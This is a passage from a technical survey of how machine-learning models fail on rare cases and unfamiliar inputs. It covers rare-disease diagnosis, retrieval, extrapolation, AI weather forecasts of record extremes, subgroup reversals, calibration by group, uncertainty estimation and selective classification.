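Failures on rare cases can be especially harmful in medicine. Badhe and colleagues cite MIMIC-RD, a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. The models had the patient information they needed, so they may not have learned which signs go with which disease, or they may have learned this and still preferred a more common diagnosis.

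Preferring the common diagnosis can be correct on average. Suppose a disease affects one person in 50,000, and a certain set of signs appears in 90% of people with the disease and one in 1,000 people without it. Only about 2% of people with those signs have the disease. A model that has learned all of these figures and names only the most likely diagnosis could miss everyone who has the disease. These misses are noise in the earlier decomposition, so more training data wouldn't prevent them, but asking the model for a list of possible diagnoses might.

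The 60% figure doesn't distinguish this kind of miss from a lack of knowledge. To measure the effect of rarity, researchers would need to test the same models on common and rare diseases, giving them comparable information each time. A result for open models also doesn't show how well the strongest commercial models would do.

Badhe and colleagues describe a similar contrast in law, where models may do well on standard bar exam questions but often invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedures and rarely cited cases.

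### Looking facts up

With retrieval, a search program finds relevant text and adds it to the question, so the model doesn't have to rely only on what it has stored. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right Wikipedia passage for each question, the models became much more accurate and did better on rare facts than on common ones. A real system, however, has to find the right passage first.

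Mallen and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3 the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search for each question in PopQA. Its answers changed from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%, so overall accuracy rose from about 34% to 41%. Whether the paragraph helped or hurt depended mostly on the quality of the search. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions where GPT-3's answer became right, but for only 14% of those where it became wrong.

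The answers that retrieval made wrong were mostly about popular subjects, on which the model was already accurate. Mallen and colleagues therefore used retrieval only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold. The best version of this method reached 46.5% accuracy, about five points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

Search programs can have the same weakness on rare items as language models, because many of them are also trained on examples. A dense retriever is a neural network that turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. BM25, an older method, is not trained on examples and scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on PopQA. The table shows how often the right answer appeared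 in the top ten passages, grouped by how often the question's subject occurs.

| Method | Subject occurs 10 to 100 times | 100 to 10,000 times | More than 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (dense) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (dense) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR (dense, with extra training) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed, a strong dense retriever, was 35 points worse on the rarest subjects than on the most common ones, partly because dense retrievers tend to confuse similar names. When Zhang and colleagues asked where Pope John XIX was born, Contriever returned a page about John X of Antioch, apparently because it matched the common word "John" and missed the numeral.

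RPDR is Contriever with extra training on questions about rare subjects. Zhang and colleagues generated about 86,000 such questions and trained a second model to reconstruct each question from the list of numbers Contriever produced for it. They then trained Contriever only on the questions the second model could reconstruct, expecting these to be easier to learn. This raised the success rate on the rarest subjects to 74.5%, compared with 66.8% after training on the same number of rare questions chosen at random.

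Better retrieval led to better answers, though accuracy remained low. On the rarest subjects, GPT-3.5 answered 22.7% of questions correctly without retrieval, 30.5% with BM25 and 41.4% with RPDR. On the most common subjects, it scored 50.3% without retrieval, and BM25 lowered this to 42.6%. The scoring requires an exact match with the recorded answer, so it rejects some correct answers that are worded differently. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a newer model may use the same passages better.

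The selection method leaves out the hardest names, since the second model can't reconstruct them. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 50 of RPDR's failures and found that 72% involved names with unusual spellings or structures. BM25 handles many of these well because it only has to match the letters. A classifier that sends each question to whichever method is more likely to succeed raised the success rate on the rarest subjects from 74.5% to 79.1%.

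Retrieval also can't supply a fact that is missing from the documents it searches. PopQA measures popularity by Wikipedia page views, so every subject has at least a page to find. A question about a local court's rules, or one whose answer exists only in a language with little text online, may have no such page. Even when the documents exist, the top results may all repeat the more common of two accounts, in which case retrieval would not make the model more likely to mention the other.

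## Inputs unlike the training data

The training loss doesn't directly constrain what a model does with inputs that have no close counterpart in its training data.

Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the right answers are the same four numbers. The rule

prediction = x + k × x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/24

fits all four examples perfectly whatever the value of k, because one of the factors is zero at each of them. At x = 4 the prediction is 4 + k. If k is 0 the rule gives 4, and if k is 10 it gives 14, but the training loss is zero in both cases. The choice between such rules depends on other things, such as the form of the model, its starting parameters and the optimiser.

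More data of the same kind may not help a model handle inputs unlike its training data. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can have the lowest possible average loss over an entire population, be nearly perfect on it, and still fail on another population where a shortcut it learned no longer works. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

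### What networks do away from the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of some very wide, simple networks approach a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If such a network learned x² accurately for inputs between −2 and 2, then continued in a straight line with the curve's slope at 2, it would predict 12 instead of 16 at x = 4, and 36 instead of 100 at x = 10.

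Networks that process images and text often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to drift towards a constant. The constant is usually close to the best answer a model could give without looking at the input:

best constant = the c that minimises the average of loss(c, yᵢ) over all training answers yᵢ

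For squared error, this is the average training answer, which is 0.1 in the earlier example of one number for two groups. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label, so the drift also tends to lower the classifier's confidence. If 2% of the training X-rays show a disease, an unfamiliar image would push the predicted probability towards 2%, and a program that reports the more likely answer would report no disease, the correct answer for most of the training X-rays.

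Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight data sets, with three kinds of loss. The changes from the training data included added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar a set of test inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell those inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier separated the two, the closer the main network's predictions usually came to the best constant prediction.

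Kang and colleagues trace the drift toward a constant output to how a network passes information between layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters and adds constants called biases. Training inputs produce internal signals that lie mostly in the few directions that the next matrix responds to strongly. Signals from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink. If each of ten layers let through only 80% of the usual signal, about 11% would remain at the end, and the biases would largely determine the output. In networks trained on small images, Kang and colleagues calculated the output from the biases alone and found that it was close to the best constant.

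There are exceptions. Inputs deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions further from the constant. The predictions of a network trained to estimate people's ages drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but rose when they contained random specks. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong response if it contains a feature the network uses.

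The straight-line result and the drift to a constant are probably compatible. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit in one direction, while the pixel values in an unfamiliar photograph stay within a fixed range and only their arrangement is new.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides a large test on real events. Physics-based models predict changes in the atmosphere by solving equations for its motion and energy. Recent AI models instead learn from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the leading physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

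The researchers divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the AI models' training data. Any more extreme value in 2020 counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The events are not independent, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and on several days.

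With two readings a day, the heat records make up about 0.09% of all cells and times in 2020. If the squared error on them were ten times as large as elsewhere, the overall mean squared error would rise by less than 1%.

| | All weather in 2020 | Records in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not | HRES beat all three at almost all lead times |
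| Wind speed | All three beat HRES at nearly all lead times | HRES beat all three at almost all lead times |

HRES had its largest advantage on records in forecasts made a short time ahead, and a smaller one in forecasts made more than five days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts of heat records were usually too cool. The error grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. With a hard cap at the old record, a day that beat it by 4°C would produce an error of 4°C. HRES had a much smaller bias for heat and wind, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The AI models also tended to err on the same events, so averaging their forecasts would probably not remove the bias.

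### Judging a forecast only on extremes

Testing forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme can be misleading. A forecaster who predicts a disaster every day will do very well if the test includes only disasters. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Even the best possible forecaster would seem to underestimate extremes in such a test. Suppose a day's temperature differs from normal by the sum of a predictable part with a standard deviation of 3°C and an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 1°C, both following bell curves. The best single forecast is the predictable part. It will average 4.5°C above normal on days that turn out 5°C above, and 9°C above normal on days that turn out 10°C above. The shortfall grows with the size of the extreme even for this forecaster, so a growing bias is not enough to show that a model has a cap.

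This effect doesn't explain HRES's smaller bias, since a physical simulation with equally good information would fall short by the same amount on average. Exaggerating extremes could still have reduced HRES's bias, and HRES did predict slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

Zhang and colleagues made two checks. In the first, they selected events by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping only cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. This check used far fewer events, included only one AI model, and left out every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

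The second check counted false alarms as well as missed records. They adjusted every forecast by the same multiple of its usual variation:

adjusted forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation of the forecasts

A positive gain makes a model predict more heat records, so it can correct forecasts whose only fault is predicting too few. Zhang and colleagues varied the gain from −1.5 to 1.5 and each time calculated the share of predicted records that occurred and the share of actual records that the model predicted. For any given value of one share, HRES did better on the other than GraphCast did. HRES also did better than Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. This is good evidence that the AI models were worse at identifying when and where records would occur, and did not just predict too few of them.

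### Whether the records were really new

It is less certain that the models failed because the events were outside their training data. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, so some of the records may have been less extreme than weather it had already seen. The operational version was also trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, and HRES still beat it on records, so a complete absence of examples can't explain that result. The rarity of extreme weather in the training data may also have contributed, and so may training on squared error, which favours a smooth average of the possible outcomes.

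Weather that breaks a local record can still resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024. The suggested explanation is that the storm resembled past extremes in other regions, so the model could apply patterns it had learned from them.

Results for other individual cases are mixed. In a talk on the study, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. AI models are often better at predicting the path of a tropical cyclone, but they underestimate the intensity of the strongest ones. In earlier research that the study cites, one AI model forecast strong cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. This is more direct evidence that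 missing examples cause some of the errors.

### Newer weather models

The models in the main comparison give one forecast for each place and time. Newer probabilistic models estimate how likely each possible outcome is, and their training rewards accurate probabilities instead of a small squared error. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they learn from the same historical data.

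The October 2026 preprint *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* reports the opposite for heat. It compares probabilistic AI models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. The AI models missed far fewer heat records, and their probabilities for extreme heat were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often it occurred. They also outperformed a statistically corrected version of the ensemble. AI models with additional training on the Centre's operational data outperformed its physics-based forecasts when the researchers checked both against weather station readings.

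The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one compares single forecasts and the other compares probabilities. Together they suggest that much of the older models' weakness came from how developers trained them, rather than being an unavoidable result of learning from past weather. But the newer models differ in other ways too, and the preprint covers only heat over land. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) lists further conflicting results. One study found that AI models were slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events, a much milder standard than breaking a record.

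Zhang and colleagues propose adding simulated extremes to the training data or building physical laws into the models, but they didn't test either on their set of records. For now, they recommend that forecasters run both kinds of model in parallel.

### When a better model does worse

A developer who can't test models in every future setting may choose the one that is most accurate on familiar data. This often works. For example, when researchers train many models on data from one set of hospitals and test them on data from another, the models that do best on the first set usually do best on the second.

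Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for exceptions within the new setting. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set and recorded which of the new examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a chosen size that makes the following correlation as low as possible:

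correlation across models between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset

If the correlation is negative, models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse on the subset. The table gives the largest subset for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

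| New setting | Correlation, all examples | Share of examples in subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments about other groups | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs from another location | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |

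In the wildlife data, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while those left out tended to show centred animals in daylight. In a collection of drawings and photographs of objects, the largest subset made up only 6% of the new examples. For the slides from hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may account for the negative figure.

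Because the method searches for the subset with the lowest correlation, it could find a low correlation by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the subsets and 20% to adjust the method, then calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. With 20,000 chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.97 for images chosen by OODSelect, 0.85 for images chosen at random, and −0.07 for the images that models most often got wrong. The effect was weaker but still present when the models used for choosing and testing had different architectures, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the particular models used for the search.

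But the researchers used the same X-rays to choose the subset and to measure the effect, so the results don't show what share of future patients would belong to such a subset.

The size of a subset can also exaggerate how many people are affected. Suppose better models do worse on 10 patients, and every model is right about another 50. Accuracy on all 60 still falls as the models improve, so the correlation is about as negative as it is for the 10 alone. A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy falls, which could be 20 percentage points or less than one.

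Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. If a diseased patient's X-ray is labelled "healthy", a better model is more likely to recognise the disease and be marked wrong. The comparison with the most misclassified images helps rule out examples that are hard for every model, but it doesn't rule out labelling errors. Some results do fit a clinical explanation. The X-ray models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions affecting the lining of the lungs or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

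In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The measurements don't support a claim this strong, because a moderate negative correlation doesn't mean that the best model comes last. In their published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues make the more limited claim that the usual positive correlation can result from combining different kinds of examples. The evidence supports that claim, which gives developers a reason to examine parts of a new setting separately even when average performance looks good.

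Large pretrained models that connect images and text did not show the reversal, and their correlations on the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this does not prove robustness, because both settings may have been unlike the models' training data, or both may have been included in it.

### A stopped school bus

Driving produces many unusual situations, but it is often hard to tell whether novelty caused a particular mistake. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless cars after a news report about one that passed a stopped school bus. According to the agency's opening file, the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and past its other side while children were getting off.

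The opening file covers what the car did, but not whether such scenes were missing from Waymo's training data. School buses are common on American roads, although encounters with stopped ones make up a small part of all driving. The car could have misread the scene, or recognised the bus and applied the wrong rule about when to move. The case shows that a system with extensive driving experience can make a serious mistake in an uncommon situation, but it is not evidence for any one of these causes.

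### Progress on unfamiliar games

Recent language models have improved rapidly on a test designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and observing what happens. People can solve all the environments. In the foundation's tests with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, the best model's score rose from 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

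This is strong evidence against the view that trained networks can handle only close copies of their training examples. The foundation doesn't publish the environments it uses for these scores, so a model can't recall their solutions. But the format is public, and developers can train models on similar games. The environments may therefore be new to a model even if the kind of task is not, much as the Dubai storm set a local record but resembled storms elsewhere.

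The score also depends on the harness, the software through which the model plays. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI features for managing the information the model keeps available as it plays. A large part of the shortfall on the standard harness therefore came from how the software handled that information rather than from an inability to work out new rules.

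ARC-AGI-3 also lets a system learn from its mistakes during the test. A model that reads an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner usually gives one answer and gets no immediate feedback, and a heatwave warning is useful only if it comes before the heat. Gains on games don't show that models have improved equally in those situations. Because the headline score is an average over environments, it can't show whether the remaining failures are concentrated in one kind of game.

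## Confidence, abstention and guarantees in classifiers

Software that misreads an X-ray does less harm if it also flags the reading as uncertain, because a radiologist can then check the image. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. That probability works as a warning only if it is low when the model is likely to be wrong, including on rare cases, minority groups and novel inputs.

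### Confidence and calibration

A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of answer j = e^(zⱼ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ))

The model gives the answer with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

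To measure calibration, researchers sort test cases into bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

For example, a model might give 600 answers with 90% confidence and get 80% of them right, and 400 answers with 60% confidence and get 60% of them right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

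Neural networks are often overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. With two possible answers and raw scores of 4 and 0, setting T to 2 reduces the confidence from 98% to 88% without changing the answer. The developer chooses T using labelled data not used in training, so that average confidence matches accuracy on that data.

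A model can be well calibrated but uninformative. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that predicts a 10% risk for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

### Calibration by group

Calibration is also an average, so it can hide a weak group as average accuracy does. Suppose a model gives every answer with 80% confidence. It is right 82% of the time on nine-tenths of the cases and 62% of the time on the other tenth. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 62% = 80%, so its expected calibration error is zero, although its confidence is 18 points too high on the smaller group. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it would change the confidence by the same amount in both groups.

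Using a single temperature to correct confidence for all classes can make the estimates worse for rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that models trained on unbalanced data often mistake a rare class for a common one but seldom do the reverse. Their predictions therefore tend to be overconfident for common classes and underconfident for rare ones. A temperature that lowers all confidence reduces the overconfidence but worsens the underconfidence. Li and colleagues instead fit a separate temperature for each class. Correcting by class is easier than correcting by groups of people, because the software always has the predicted class but may not have a person's ethnicity.

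Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, measured a model's overconfidence in twelve groups defined by race and education. They trained the model, which combines many small decision trees, on answers from 4,591 American adults. It predicted, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative each person expected the impact of AI to be. The table shows five of the groups.

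| Group | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or other, some college | 54.4% | 56.1% | 1.7 points |
| White, some college | 54.8% | 58.2% | 3.4 points |
| White, college degree | 50.2% | 56.4% | 6.2 points |
| Black, high school or less | 47.2% | 56.5% | 9.3 points |
| Hispanic, college degree | 44.3% | 55.9% | 11.6 points |

Across the twelve groups, accuracy varied by more than ten percentage points, but average confidence varied by little more than two. Confidence was therefore almost no help in identifying the groups for which the model was less accurate. Some of the range is probably due to chance. The groups with the lowest and highest overconfidence contain only 144 and 209 people, so their accuracy figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, and picking the extremes from twelve groups exaggerates the difference.

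Small groups also tend to have a higher expected calibration error, even when a model is perfectly calibrated. If a bin contains ten cases predicted with 80% confidence, its accuracy will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, purely by chance. With 1,000 cases, the average difference is about 1 point. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses other measures to compare groups of unequal size.

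A mistake in calculating calibration error can have a larger effect. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, studied detectors that estimate the probability that a picture of a face is fake. A preliminary version reported significant differences in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance, but Biswas traced them to a fault in how the software grouped images into bins by score. Many images had the same score, and the software left these in their original order, with real images together and fakes together. Some bins therefore contained only real images and others only fakes. In one case, the software calculated an error of 26.8 percentage points when the correct value was 0.8.

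After the correction, Biswas found no statistically significant difference in calibration between any groups. The largest estimated difference was for age, where the error in the worst group was 4.5 points higher than the overall error, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 6.2. The test covered only 70 people, so it could easily have missed differences of a few points.

Some developers try to treat groups equally by removing information about group membership from a model's internal representation. Parikh and colleagues show that this conflicts with calibration by group when the outcome is more common in one group. If nothing in the representation differs between groups, the average predicted risk must be the same for both. If a disease affects 35% of group A and 15% of group B, an average predicted risk of 25% for each group is 10 points too low for A and 10 points too high for B.

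In one of their tests, on census income records, removing this information made the model worse at distinguishing high earners from low earners. Its score fell from 0.89 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. The difference between the groups in how far the average prediction was from the true rate rose from 2 to 23 percentage points.

### Uncertainty from noise and from ignorance

A 50% probability can mean that the outcome is hard to predict from the available information, or that the model's training data included too few similar cases. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from noise and would remain even with the best possible predictor. Suitable training data could reduce the second kind, called epistemic. The distinction matters when software passes difficult cases to a person. A doctor with the same record can't remove the noise, but may have seen patients whose condition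 was missing from the training data.

One way to tell them apart is to train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting parameters or in some other way. For a yes-or-no question, let pᵢ be the probability of "yes" from model i, and m the average of these probabilities. Then

m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the first term estimates the noise, and the second estimates ignorance by measuring how much the models disagree.

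| Probabilities from four models | Average | Total uncertainty | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10%, 90%, 10%, 90% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal unreliable predictions only if the models generalise differently where training data is missing. Networks with the same design, training data and optimiser may all generalise in the same way. If every network in an ensemble learns to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them, all of them will confidently mislabel a waterbird on land, and their agreement will make the wrong label seem reliable.

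### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier's confidence should fall as inputs become less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that in ReLU networks, a common type, confidence almost always rises instead if the input moves far enough away.

These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply a linear formula in each one. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in a single region. From then on, the difference between the raw scores of two answers changes at a constant rate. With only two possible answers, after a distance t,

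probability of the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αt + β)))

where α and β are constants for that region. Unless α is exactly zero, the probability of one of the answers approaches 100% as t grows. If α is 0.5 and β is 0, it is 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.3% at a distance of 10, even if no training example lies anywhere near. Temperature scaling only delays this. Dividing the scores by T means that the input has to move T times as far to reach the same confidence.

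Photographs can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and a model's confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar ones, as described earlier. But its confidence may still be higher than its accuracy on them justifies.

Hein and colleagues propose training image classifiers to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes how their method searches around each such input for the point where confidence is highest and reduces it there. Hein and colleagues report that this greatly lowered confidence on such inputs and left the error on ordinary test images about the same. A developer still has to choose which unfamiliar inputs to train on, and the network may not give the same low confidence to other kinds of novel input.

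### Recalibration and novelty detection

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty on data that differ from the training data. Biswas cites it as evidence that calibration generally gets worse on such data. More recent studies have examined when a correction fitted to familiar data still works on novel data.

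Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, tested uncertainty estimates for predictions of the properties of materials. These predictions are numbers, so their uncertainty is expressed as an error bar. In one experiment, they trained networks on compounds without fluorine to predict the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms. A network's average error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds and 1.091 on compounds with fluorine. For the fluorine compounds, the error bars from an ensemble of five networks were often too short to reach the true value.

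Another method, which sampled 500 variations of a single trained network, gave longer error bars. They were longer than necessary for familiar compounds but covered the errors on fluorine compounds better. A correction that shortens such bars to suit familiar compounds also shortens them where the model is most often wrong. Dale and colleagues therefore conclude that calibrating on familiar data can worsen the estimates on novel data. In some tests, however, the correction helped on novel data even though it failed on familiar data.

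They also tested whether the error bars identified what the networks had not learned. They trained the networks in stages, each time adding the compounds with the most uncertain predictions to the training data. If the error bars did identify these gaps, the networks should have improved faster than they would with compounds added at random. For the energy predictions, this method did no better than random selection until the networks had trained on about 20% of the available fluorine compounds. For the band gap, no method beat random selection on fluorine compounds. These results concern numerical predictions, so they don't show how often the same problem affects classifiers.

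Biswas found a similar problem in a deepfake detector. The fakes came from 21 image generators, some much harder to detect than others. One correction used labelled images from the same generator as the test images, while another used images from six familiar generators and then stayed fixed. The table shows the expected calibration error for four generators, in percentage points. Separation measures how well the detector tells fakes from real images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

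| Generator | Separation | No correction | Correction for the same generator | Correction from familiar generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blendface | 0.94 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| ddim | 0.77 | 19.7 | 1.8 | 18.0 |
| DiT | 0.52 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 43.2 |
| pixart | 0.43 | 58.0 | 2.4 | 51.4 |

The fixed correction worked well on generators that the detector already handled well and hardly helped on the others. Using labelled images from the right generator removed most of the error in every case, and about 100 were usually enough, though developers may have none for a new generator. Even after this correction, the detector may not have been able to recognise fakes from DiT. About 83% of the test images were fake, so a correction that gives nearly every image an 83% probability of being fake would be well calibrated without separating fakes from real images.

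A novelty detector flags unusual inputs without using labels. The simplest kind flags every input for which the model's confidence is below a threshold, so it misses novel inputs if confidence stays high on them. Other kinds compare new inputs, or the model's outputs on them, with a familiar set.

Biswas tested both approaches on batches of images with three detectors. Average entropy, which is highest when probabilities are close to 50%, tended to be higher for generators that the detectors handled badly. Its correlation with separation was −0.84, −0.38 and −0.95 in the three detectors. The other approach measured how far the scores in a batch differed from those on familiar images, and its correlation with separation was 0.96 in the first detector but −0.34 and −0.94 in the others. A threshold that worked for the first detector would therefore flag the wrong generators in the others, though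 the third detector used a different familiar set, which may explain part of its reversal. With the first detector, entropy almost perfectly distinguished the 14 generators on which the fixed correction had an error above 10 points. That result is for batches, so it doesn't show that entropy can identify individual fakes that the detector gets wrong.

### Abstaining below a threshold

Software can abstain when a classifier's confidence is below a threshold and pass those cases to a person. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and usually improves average accuracy on the remaining cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how this affects each group on five data sets where models often learn shortcuts. They trained the models to minimize average loss, without group labels.

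Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models answered fewer cases. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell, so the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as the answer rate fell from 100% to 50%, but accuracy on the second-worst group rose more, from 77% to 95%.

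In the X-ray task, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. It did worst on patients who had fluid but no chest tube or other support device. As with the collapsed lungs described earlier, these patients may be untreated, and a confident wrong answer could keep a radiologist from seeing their X-rays.

To explain the results, Jones and colleagues examined the margins of the predictions. For a yes-or-no question, they convert a confidence of p to

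c = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 0 at a confidence of 50%, about 1 at 88% and about 2 at 98%. The margin is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. With a threshold of τ on this scale, the model is right on cases with margins of at least τ, wrong on those with margins of −τ or less, and abstains on those in between. If F(τ) is the share of a group's cases with margins below τ, the group's accuracy on answered cases is

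accuracy = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

The next table applies this formula to three imaginary groups. Their margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.25 for C. Each cell gives accuracy on answered cases, followed by the answer rate.

| Lowest confidence for an answer | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no abstention) | 93%, 100% | 69%, 100% | 40%, 100% |
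| 88% | 99%, 70% | 82%, 38% | 32%, 33% |
| 98% | 99.9%, 31% | 91%, 7% | 23%, 5% |

A higher threshold removes cases with margins near zero, both right and wrong. Most of the answers that remain are right in A and B, but most are wrong in C because most of C's curve lies below zero. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric curves, including bell curves, a group's accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below 50%. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA started below 50% and fell, consistent with the theorem. On Waterbirds and the X-rays it started above 50%, but the curves had a longer tail of confident mistakes, so the theorem doesn't apply.

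Group B becomes more accurate in this example, but abstention still favours A. Suppose 90% of cases come from A and 10% from B. At the 88% threshold, the model withholds about 28% of all its right answers and 87% of its wrong ones. If it withheld those same proportions in each group, B's accuracy would rise to 92% instead of 82%. Jones and colleagues made the same comparison on all five data sets and found that the worst group did substantially worse than it would have if the model had withheld the same proportions of right and wrong answers in every group.

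Abstention worked much better when the groups started with similar accuracy. Jones and colleagues trained models with smaller gaps between groups using group DRO, which minimises the largest group error. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as the models abstained more, at close to the rate expected if abstentions were split evenly across groups, though it fell slightly short on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

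Two groups can start with equal accuracy and still get different results. If B's margins were twice as spread out but its initial accuracy were still 69%, its accuracy at the 88% threshold would be 76%. In the experiments, robust training made the groups' entire margin curves more alike, which explains why the groups improved together.

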